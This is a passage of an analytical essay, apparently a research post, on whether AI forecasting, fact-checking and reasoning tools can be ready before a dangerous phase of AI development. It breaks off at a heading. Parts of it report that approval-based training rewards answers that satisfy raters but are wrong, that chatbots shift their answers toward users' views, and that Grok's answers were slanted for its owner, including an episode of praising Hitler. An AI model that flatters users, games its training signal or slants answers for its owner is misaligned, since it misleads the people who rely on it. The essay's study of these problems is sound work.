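A forecast of which judges would resist an unlawful order mainly helps the person planning to give that order, especially if nobody else has the forecast, whereas a forecast of next year's harvest helps everyone who reads it.

A commenter on a forum post by Lizka, who helped present Forethought's design sketches, wrote that governments will probably get powerful tools before the public does. In the extreme case the commenter described, a government with authoritarian leanings and far better strategic insight than its opponents could work out how to take power permanently. It would not need to misinform anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed.

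An early lead could also grow, because whoever has the best tools can turn better information into money or influence and use those to stay ahead. Forethought imagines two outcomes. In one, the leaders' own AI systems learn from the same polluted information as everyone else's, so even the people shaping the news lose track of events. In the other, the leaders keep accurate tools for themselves and leave everyone else confused indefinitely. Forethought does not know which is more likely.

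80,000 Hours replies with a version of the argument from error. It thinks that people with truly malicious intentions are not that common, and that good tools would prevent more bad outcomes than they enable.

But a few users can matter if they do enough damage. Suppose 100 governments adopt a forecasting system. It saves each of 98 well-meaning governments from a mistake that would have done 1 unit of harm, and raises each of the other two's chance of seizing power permanently by one percentage point. The system then does more harm than good if a seizure of power is more than 4,900 times as bad as an ordinary mistake (98 ÷ 0.02). A seizure of power could easily be that bad in a large country with nuclear weapons, though this is less plausible in a small one.

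The division into malice and error also leaves out ordinary self-interest. 80,000 Hours lists companies that pollute rivers among its examples of bad fact-checking, prediction or negotiation. A factory owner may fully understand the consequences of dumping waste and do it anyway to save money, because other people bear them. Better forecasts might only help the owner avoid getting caught.

80,000 Hours relies on wide access to the tools for the most extreme risks, and thinks achieving this may take dedicated effort. In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden says that if the tools are powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may all need them at about the same time so they can check one another.

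A reply to the comment on Lizka's post considers when this would work. Checking whether a plan concentrates power often takes less work than devising one that does, so defenders with the same tool have an advantage if they can see most of what the other side is doing. They may lose that advantage if the planners disguise their aims so well that nobody knows what to check for, or have much more computing power. Defenders also have to be able to act on what they learn. An opposition party that accurately forecasts a coup, for example, still needs courts, journalists or soldiers who will listen.

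There is little public evidence about this mechanism, and a government that had such a system would have good reason to hide it. The nearest example is the forecasting founder's $2 million on Kalshi, which shows that better foresight can be worth money but provides little evidence about whether it can bring lasting political power.

### How a tool can learn to mislead

A tool can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Forethought worries about this most in conceptual research, which aims to clarify ideas and includes questions such as which AI systems, if any, deserve moral consideration. In its extreme example, people might hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

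The problem can start with ordinary training on reward signals. In this training, people rank several answers to each prompt, and a second model learns to predict the rankings and supplies the scores (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

Suppose a developer uses this method to train a model on the question of what deserves moral consideration. Some of its answers are careful and note unresolved cases. Others offer a neat criterion that fails in cases most readers won't think of. The raters have no answer key and tend to rank the neat criterion higher because it feels more satisfying. Training makes such answers more common, and ratings go up. The developer, who has no other measure of quality, concludes that the model is getting better at philosophy. If the developer then uses this model to judge the next one, the error carries over.

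A small bias in the ratings is enough for training to increase the share of wrong answers. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that the wrong answer wins against the right one, and suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by *w* / (1 − *w*). In the table, 20% of answers are wrong at the start. In conceptual research, raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time. In forecasting, actual events decide which answer wins, and the wrong one wins only 40% of the time, by luck.

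| Rounds of training | Wrong answers in conceptual research | Wrong answers in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

These illustrative figures show why Forethought is much less worried about forecasting. Forecasts are scored against what actually happens, which is a noisy signal but rewards accuracy on average, so more training helps. Forecasts of the distant future are an exception, because nobody can score them in time. Very trusted forecasters could also change the events they predict, for example by causing a bank run, though Forethought thinks this would take far more trust than AI forecasters have now.

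In *Project ideas*, also for Forethought, Finnveden suggests finding methods that work where people can check the answers and applying them where they can't. For example, developers could use factual questions to train a system to spot arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true, and then use it on philosophy. The system could well catch faults that occur in both fields, such as selective evidence. But nobody could confirm that it still worked in philosophy, and it would miss any faults found only there. By 2026 Forethought still had no clear idea of how to solve this problem.

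Timoneda's experiment offers some evidence of how far training on approval affects current systems. It consisted of 7,500 conversations between systems from six developers and scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned identity. All six systems moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four gave almost the same answer to strong sceptics and strong believers, and all six condemned Nazism to everyone. Grok was the clearest exception on climate. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 when users revealed no views and 6.78 with strong sceptics.

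Current systems readily agree with their users. Developers can largely prevent this where they know the right answer, but in conceptual research they do not, so they have nothing to check the system's answers against. The experiment cannot show whether any system is already misleading people about conceptual questions, because it measured only shifts towards the user's opinion. It would not have detected a model that gave everyone the same neat but mistaken philosophy.

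### Owners who adjust the answers

Owners can also bias a tool on purpose, and Grok is the best-documented case. The New Republic (2026), a magazine hostile to Musk's politics, describes a July 2025 article by the fact-checking site PolitiFact on four times that Grok changed to match Musk's beliefs. Besides the "white genocide" episode, the list includes an instruction not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. In July, after xAI rewrote Grok's instructions to embrace politically incorrect statements, Grok praised Hitler for most of a day. Days later, journalists noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

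Changing particular answers seems to be easier than changing a model's general leaning. In a 2025 study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' political answers and perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies. In a later *Washington Post* test described by Digital Trends, xAI's Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

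Timoneda found a subtler change between two versions of Grok. The February 2026 version shifted its answers on abortion towards the user's side, whether liberal or conservative. On a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most permissive), it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users. By July, a newer version averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with them but still gave strong conservatives very restrictive answers (0.83).

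Both versions often refused to answer. If refusals count as neutral, their overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit of averages would have missed most of the change. Nobody can query the older version any more, so Timoneda could detect the change only by using saved conversations. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tried a method for detecting ideological steering on Grok 4's published instructions, suggests that regular tests could make such changes easier to find.

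A slant in an AI tool does not prove that its owner intended it. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change. OpenAI says it aims for neutrality, but its system averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.

An October 2026 study by Convovo, a research and design studio, is open to the same doubt. It told two models to name the candidate a voter should choose in each of 479 American races. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) explains that these shares leave out refusals and votes for other parties. When Convovo listed the candidates and turned off web search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. The consumer apps refused the original question, so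 the result matters most for products that other companies build on these models.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, could spread a slant more widely. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it collected were largely adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but it cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while English Wikipedia did not cite it. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details online.

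Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a text classifier to compare Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as if a more conservative author had written them, compared with about half of the Democratic ones. The most liberal politicians' biographies shifted to the left. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money showed no clear extra shift, which suggests that Grokipedia exaggerates differences more than it helps its owner's allies. However, the classifier cannot always distinguish taking a side from describing one. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models, including Grok, to rate articles about politicians, and all four rated Grokipedia's as less neutral than Wikipedia's.

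Governments can also influence what these systems say. A July 2025 order by President Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as possible consumer fraud. The New Republic describes this as political pressure, and Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* describes federal buying power as a way to shape the values in AI models. Disclosure rules could protect users if officials applied them evenly. But a government has less reason to keep a better tool for itself if it can influence the one everyone uses.

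### Early tools that stay in use

A biased tool does less damage if people soon leave it for a better one. Finnveden's *Project ideas* gives reasons they may not switch. Reputations take a long time to build, so a tool that fills a niche first may keep a "semi-permanent advantage" over later ones. People may also ask an assistant to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so lose the chance to change their minds.

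*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) presents a fictional scenario in which conservatives, progressives and centrists each have their own reasoning assistant by 2028. A more accurate assistant exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival has become good at making people distrust it. The three groups' assistants come to agree on facts that people can check quickly, but they keep their users by moving disagreements to claims that nobody can test.

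People seem to trust current AI systems more than their accuracy warrants. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's test of four leading chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal says that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. That figure is based on Anthropic's research on its own users, many of whom may have been asking for things that needed no checking. In a Pew survey that Сизов cites, however, only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information.

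The evidence that such trust lasts is much weaker. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, according to a count that Koch and Posztos cite. Its errors could therefore spread to people who never open the encyclopedia, but the count also shows that a newcomer can quickly gain ground on an incumbent as trusted as Wikipedia. It is also unclear whether users want partisan assistants. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers, and *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that more users trusted neutral ones. These systems are only a few years old, so nobody can yet know how long people will stay loyal to them.

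Forethought advises getting people to use early versions of tools that have few users, even if those versions aren't very good, because this builds familiarity and brings feedback. Early release seems to invite trust lock-in, but Forethought answers that some tool will gain the first-mover advantage anyway, so it is not clear that launching earlier makes a bad outcome more likely. It adds that if people who worry about lock-in hold back, they may leave the advantage to builders who don't worry about it.

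Suppose people judge claims correctly 60% of the time unaided. A charity could promote a tool now that raises this to 70%, and in two years a better one will raise it to 85%. Early users gain 10 percentage points for two years. If they then stay with the old tool, they do 15 points worse than they would with the new one, and after 16 months this loss outweighs the earlier gain. But if a company was about to win the same users with an equally weak tool, the charity's launch leaves them no worse off, and its tool may be less misleading.

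Forethought's answer therefore works only where someone else would soon offer a tool instead. It is convincing for fact-checking on social media, where Grok already has many users and its owner has a record of interfering, so waiting would leave that work to xAI. Early adoption is fairly safe for short-term forecasting because developers of a better tool can show its accuracy later by publishing its scores.

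The answer is weakest for conceptual research, where Forethought worries that people may adopt tools too readily, before anyone has a good way to evaluate them. A careful group that built such a tool first would probably not bias it on purpose, but could train it on answers that people merely find satisfying. The group would have no reliable way to notice the mistake, and its good reputation would make users less likely to check for it.

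## Whether the tools can be ready before the most dangerous period

Advocates accept some risk of misplaced trust in early tools mainly because of timing. Forethought argues that a small speedup can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. If a protective tool comes into use a week before the AI capability it is meant to guard against, instead of a week after, people can use it when deciding what to do. Those two weeks can therefore matter as much as two years would in calmer times.

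Finnveden expects that, by default, AI will be able to invent frightening technologies before it can work out good policy for handling them, because invention probably gives it more quick feedback. Faster general progress also makes any delay in the tools matter more. If AI improves at twice its earlier pace, a tool that arrives three months late is behind by six months of progress at the earlier pace.

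### Three months, with dates

Suppose an AI company finishes a model on 1 September 2027 that can run AI research without human help, and plans to put it to work the same day. The protective tool is a forecasting service that estimates what would happen if the company went ahead, held back or made a deal with its rivals. If nobody makes a special effort to speed it up, the service will start working on 15 October, and ministries will then need three months to approve it and train their staff. The dates are illustrative.

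| What people do | Service works | Ministries use it | Company starts using the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 15 October 2027 | 15 January 2028 | 1 September 2027 | 136 days late |
| A project builds the service three months sooner | 15 July 2027 | 15 October 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 44 days late |
| The project succeeds, and ministries prepare so that approval takes one month | 15 July 2027 | 15 August 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 17 days early |
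| The project succeeds, and the company must wait 60 days | 15 July 2027 | 15 October 2027 | 31 October 2027 | 16 days early |

The project does the same work in the last three rows, but on its own it finishes too late to inform the decision. The service could still help with later choices, though these may be harder if the company's AI systems are already designing their own successors.

Nobody knows in advance when the service will be ready or when the most dangerous period will begin, so a funder has to work with probabilities. Suppose the service is equally likely to be ready at any time from a year before the period begins to a year after. Speeding it up by three months then has a one-in-eight chance (3 months out of 24) of making it ready in time when it would otherwise have been late. If the service were certain to be at least a year late, a three-month speed-up would still leave it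 late.

Whether the tool is ready in time depends on the gap between its arrival and the dangerous model's, and that gap may be less uncertain than either date. Both depend on progress in general AI, so if one comes early the other probably will too. This link helps the advocates' case if the two are likely to arrive close together, and hurts it if the tool reliably comes later.

### Two pictures of the transition

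Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several ways the transition could go. One of the most relevant here is a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. People then suddenly face extremely capable systems, possibly beyond anyone's control, while their institutions are still much like today's.

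In the other picture, "epistemics first", AI is already part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate by the time such systems arrive. Forethought thinks of it more as background infrastructure than as a tool for a single job. People who use the right AI systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and could avoid major unforced errors. Very large-scale cooperation might become feasible.

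The two scenarios call for different work now. If the explosion is silent, Forethought would prioritize preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown. Preparation for most other changes could wait until superintelligent AI can help. If epistemics come first, people should lay the groundwork for ambitious agreements and rely less on plans that assume today's ways of making decisions. They should also study how that scenario could go wrong, for example if many people's assistants actively mislead them.

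The best argument for planning around the silent picture is that AI progress may be too fast or too abrupt for any other important technology to spread before the most capable systems arrive. An epistemic tool would then reach few of the people making the decisions. Those who did act would have more leverage, because few others would be paying attention while the stakes were extreme. The setting would also be fairly predictable, since the world would still look like ours, so plans made now would still fit.

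Forethought does not find this compelling. It thinks today's systems are already close to being able to power important changes, and that technologies seldom improve in large jumps. Adoption can take time, but it can also be sudden once a product is good enough. Forethought also doubts that people are well placed in practice to help with a silent explosion. It adds that only people alive before the first big change can work on it, whereas later people can work on later ones. It suspects that the silent explosion gets too much attention because it is easier to imagine, though it does not call focusing on it clearly wrong.

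So far the world matches neither scenario. AI was already a political issue in 2026, when employees of the leading companies petitioned Washington for a slowdown. But the officials who received the petition still mostly work through hearings, briefings and reports written by people.

People who expect powerful AI equally soon still disagree about the danger. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects this is partly because many of those who worry less think transforming the physical world will take a long time. If they are right, there would be years to build and spread good tools even after AI could do the work of most scientists.

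Speeding up epistemic tools matters most if it is still undecided whether AI will transform public reasoning before the intelligence explosion. If the explosion is silent and close, the tools won't have time to spread. If AI is certain to transform public reasoning first, the tools will come without special help, though someone still has to make sure they are good. Forethought similarly says that trying to leave the silent path could be a good idea if that path is fairly likely but not already settled.

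### Agreeing on a method before it gives an answer

Acceptance of AI-based methods may also be easier to win early. Finnveden's argument for this borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know their own place in it. On many disputed questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support. Finnveden thinks that until people find out, it may be possible to persuade all sides that certain methods are reliable and that everyone gains by giving them real weight. Once the methods produce answers, anyone whose side they don't support has a motive to deny that they work.

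Suppose two governments are considering using a forecasting service to judge whether an AI treaty would hold. Both can accept the service as a fair referee before it makes a forecast. If the forecast is that one of them would probably cheat, that government will find fault with the service, and the other will trust it more.

An institution can be trusted across political lines. Finnveden cites a survey of economists about the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost and effects of American legislation. More than 30 agreed, and none disagreed, that it had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it may assume. But the survey covered economists, not politicians, and a party that dislikes an estimate can still vote for the bill.

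People are also starting to learn what answers the tools are likely to give. Supporters of a US–China treaty on AI have had some idea of what to expect since Scott Alexander received his discouraging forecasts. Finnveden's argument is now stronger for questions the tools cannot yet answer well, such as what effects a particular policy would have.

An early promise is also risky, because people would be making it before they know whether the method deserves it. It would be safer to agree on a test than on a tool. For example, two parties could agree now to consider the answers of whichever system has the best record on settled questions by a certain date. That would keep most of the benefit of committing before the answer is known, and would leave room to choose a better product.

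### The case for waiting

Someone could accept that order matters and still think it wise to wait until AI makes the tools easy to build. Forethought warns that huge amounts of AI labour may far outweigh human work on later problems. If the tools matter mainly during the critical period, they will be needed just when that labour becomes abundant.

Institutions may also adopt tools too slowly for an early start to help. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A ministry might take a year to approve a charity's forecasting service, by which time the product may be two generations old, or it might never finish approving it. Either way, the charity would gain little from having started early.

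If AI will make software cheaper to write, that is a reason to write it later, but the institutional work should start early because waiting for better models does nothing to shorten a security review. Suppose a ministry needs twelve months to bring a new service into use: three for software and nine for legal permission, security checks, data and training. Even if AI cuts the software time to almost nothing, the ministry still needs nine months, so it would have to begin on 1 December 2026 to be ready on 1 September 2027.

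The same is true of some data. Forethought suggests recording researchers' internal discussions, which could later help to train systems to automate similar work, and collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like. Both happen at human speed, so more AI labour may not make them much faster. If nobody records the discussions that lead a research team to a conclusion in 2027, they will also be hard to reconstruct later.

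Preparation can go wrong too. Officials who write rules for today's products may require a new approval for every version, which would keep them permanently a version or two behind. Staff also can't train on a tool that doesn't exist, so someone has to build a rough version for them to practise with and expect to throw it away.

The argument for waiting therefore applies strongly to a project that mainly produces code, but only weakly to one that prepares a ministry's data, permissions and habits for whatever code comes next. It is weaker still if the critical period is near, because there is less time to wait.

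### How close the period is

By late 2026 there was direct evidence about the speed of AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

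The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

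Anthropic's own figures suggest the same. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as leading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

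Forecasts moved quickly in response. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's findings had surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

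Others expect more time. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. An institution that needs nine months to get ready has plenty of time on Erdil's median but hardly any on Kokotajlo's. Even a 20% chance seems enough to justify early preparation, at least where it takes little money or effort.

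One disagreement that bears directly on epistemic tools is how fast two kinds of research judgment will improve relative to each other. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates them in an adapted version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which Lifland and colleagues maintain. The first kind is knowing which small experiments will work at full scale, which a company can check. The second is knowing whether a measurable gain reflects anything of real value, which a company mostly cannot check. In the adapted model, AI that outperforms experts at almost everything arrives in June 2027 if both kinds improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

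The slower scenario gives people 20 more months to develop epistemic AI. But advice on strategy depends on judgment that nobody can easily check. If the need for such judgment is what slows AI progress in general, it will also slow strategic advisers, and they may not be ready much before the most dangerous period. Fact-checking and short-term forecasting would gain more from the extra time because they depend less on this kind of judgment.

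### What a waiting period buys

Slowing AI development would give the tools more time to be ready before the most dangerous period, even if work on them went no faster. In November 2026 Amodei, who had called for a slower pace in September, proposed a law requiring a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day version immediately as an experiment.

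Two analyses estimate how much time this would add. Lifland gives median delays to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives delays to superintelligence. Both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

| Waiting period before each new model | AI does all AI research | AI does nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
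|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The total delay over several generations of models is shorter than the sum of the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes six more generations before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found. The delay is shorter because research continues during each wait with the best model in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

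Anthropic's other step, postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks, gains even less time. Lifland estimates a median delay of two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so the next model can benefit from what its researchers learn.

These gains are small compared with Amodei's hope, quoted by Gould and Bostock, that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two". They are less disappointing for epistemic tools, because a delay of two to five months is about as long as the speed-up in the worked example, and the two add together. A tool that needs two more years would still come too late.

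A short wait also has to give someone enough time to assess the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. The investigation took 77 days, longer than the shortest wait that Amodei proposes for the law and more than five times Anthropic's own 14-day wait. METR was studying a whole company, and a repeat could go faster. Even so, a 14-day wait does little more than delay the model if it ends before anyone has assessed it.

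### Whether anyone uses the tools for these decisions

There is very little public evidence that governments or AI companies use epistemic AI to decide how fast to develop AI. METR's team relied on interviews, surveys and its own analysis of internal data. Mowshowitz quotes METR as listing forecasts of a future model's metrics among the material Anthropic shared, so the company does make relevant predictions. But forecasting a model's metrics is much narrower than forecasting what rivals would do during a pause. Forethought wrote in 2026 that the companies, funders and governments with enough money to build the best tools may not yet see them as a priority.

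The clearest uses of these tools come from individuals who were not making decisions for a government or a company. ronbodkin built the model of research judgment with Claude Fable 5.2, and Alexander asked two forecasting systems his treaty question.

The episode also shows a limit to what better reasoning could have done. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single reason for changing their forecasts, and METR had access to internal Anthropic data that the forecasters lacked. A forecasting system reading only public sources would have lacked the same evidence, though it might still have done better than the experts. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the report, and points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier.

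Waiting periods could give companies a regular occasion to use the tools, since each one begins when a company has a powerful new model and must decide what to do with it. Anthropic's commitment bars the model only from research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. During those 14 days, staff could use the model to look for weaknesses in the company's risk assessment or to forecast how rivals would respond to a longer delay. They would have to check its answers with particular care, because the model would be helping to decide whether it should be released.

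## Ways to steer AI development towards better reasoning

A company that has to wait before using a new model will consult a forecasting tool only if a good one exists and its managers trust it. People can encourage such use directly, by improving AI's epistemic capabilities or the rules and habits around them, or indirectly, by producing tests, demonstrations or arguments that lead someone with more money to do the direct work. In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden points out that indirect work is easier in some ways because, unlike direct work, it doesn't have to last to be worth much. A demonstration can change someone's priorities even if it goes out of date within a year or a larger company overtakes the team that made it.

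Finnveden was only somewhat enthusiastic about the indirect approach because he did not know whether specialised demonstrations would convince anyone. Managers and ministers may judge AI by their general impression of how clever a model is. If a charity spends $1 million on a demonstration that has a 5% chance of making a frontier developer move $50 million into epistemic tools, the expected shift is $2.5 million. If the developer would have moved half of that money anyway, the expected shift falls to $1.25 million, only slightly more than the charity spent.

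### Questions with known answers

AI systems can learn forecasting by practising on events that have already happened, but people write too few questions about them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used language models to write the questions instead. One model read about 248,000 news articles and drafted three questions from each. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer and rewrote those that gave the answer away, which left 52,183 questions from about 745,000 drafts. The researchers then trained a small model on these questions, rewarding it for correct answers and well-calibrated probabilities. On questions from May to August 2025, its forecasts were about as good as those of much larger commercial models.

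Other teams have had similar results. In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* described how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 generated questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's prepared research notes and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

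In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own evidence as well. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome, which gave it about four training examples per event. On later events, the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

The way developers turn scores into a training signal also matters. A common method has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each score by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division can teach the model to report the wrong probability. Let *q* be the true probability that an event happens, and let *σ₁* and *σ₀* be the spread of the model's scores if it does and does not happen. With large groups, and leaving out a small constant, training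 pulls the model towards

(*q* / *σ₁*) / (*q* / *σ₁* + (1 − *q*) / *σ₀*)

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers cluster around 80%. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a forecast, *σ₀* is about four times *σ₁*. The formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), so training pulls the model's answers towards 94%, and the pull grows as they move. Leaving out the division avoids the problem. A developer who checked only which outcome the model rated most likely would hardly notice the difference.

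Generated questions have their own faults. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that news mostly covers events that happened, so yes-or-no questions drawn from it are biased towards those events. Chandak and colleagues partly avoided this by asking for names and places instead. Their model got worse at forecasting when they left in questions that revealed the answer. They also could not use Reuters or the Associated Press, which block automated collection.

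This approach clearly raises scores, but companies will probably keep using it without help, since Mantic sells forecasts and Ye's team included Amazon researchers. A charity would add more by writing the conditional questions that companies neglect, though these are harder to settle because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy that wasn't chosen.

### Models that stop at a given date

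Past-casting over decades requires a model trained only on old text. Researchers could take a model trained on text up to 1930, have it answer questions about 1940 and 1950 using several reasoning methods, and see which method came closest to what happened. They could then use that method for questions about 2050.

Two teams built large models of this kind in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one about half that size, trained on books, court records and parliamentary debates. Both models are worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff than descriptions of earlier events, as they should be. Other groups have trained models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mainly for financial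 research.

It is hard to keep modern information out of models trained on historical text. Old books carry modern library stamps and editors' notes, and software that transcribes scanned pages can insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that their model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks make a forecasting method look better than it is. Training the models to hold a conversation causes further leaks, because developers usually rely on examples from modern models. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted a training answer only if almost every word in it came from the historical passage it was based on.

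The models are also weak. On a test of easy school science questions, the 1913 model got 43.3% right, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern one. The 1930 model can learn to write one-line computer programs from examples, but not much more. A method that helps such a model may not help a strong one, and a method may fail only because the model is too weak to use it. Levine and colleagues expect to gather enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, but that would still be far behind current systems. Models trained on text up to 2015 would have much more to learn from, but they would allow tests over only about a decade.

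### Public tests

A benchmark gives developers a target and, if a computer can mark the answers, a way to train their systems. xAI and Google DeepMind both submitted systems to ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, although they could have tested them privately. That suggests they value a good public result, but it does not show that the benchmark made them work harder on forecasting.

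A target can also reward the wrong skill. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current market price. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and none reliably beat that price. A system that copied the price would therefore have been hard to beat. The Institute plans new questions and a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison with people fairer.

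Tests of other epistemic virtues are less developed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Google researchers, suggests scoring whether an AI agent notices and politely challenges a false assumption in a question. It also proposes simulated social networks in which some agents try to erase the evidence of a historical event, to see whether others restore it. It acknowledges that a loss of human skill may take years to show, by which time the technology will have changed. A developer could also train a model to challenge assumptions in questions that look like the test without making it more careful elsewhere.

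### Demonstrations for people with budgets

Non-specialists such as ministers may pay more attention to an AI that beats people in a contest than to a benchmark table. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, and de Neufville counted AI agents in five of the top ten places. Results like these helped change his mind about AI forecasting.

Investors have responded more visibly than governments. Start-ups now sell forecasts, and some of their founders trade on them. A demonstration can therefore attract money that mostly goes to uses the market would have funded anyway.

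Contests also show what the best systems can do, which may mislead a buyer who picks a different system. In the summer 2026 tournament that Wilson reports on, a team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

A trial on the buyer's own questions would be more useful. A ministry could have a forecasting service and its own analysts answer the same 100 questions over six months, without showing the analysts the service's answers, and then compare their accuracy. In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden recommends that such services start working with important institutions as soon as the services perform well, or even before. Starting earlier builds a record sooner, but a poor first trial could put officials off for years.

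### Computing power

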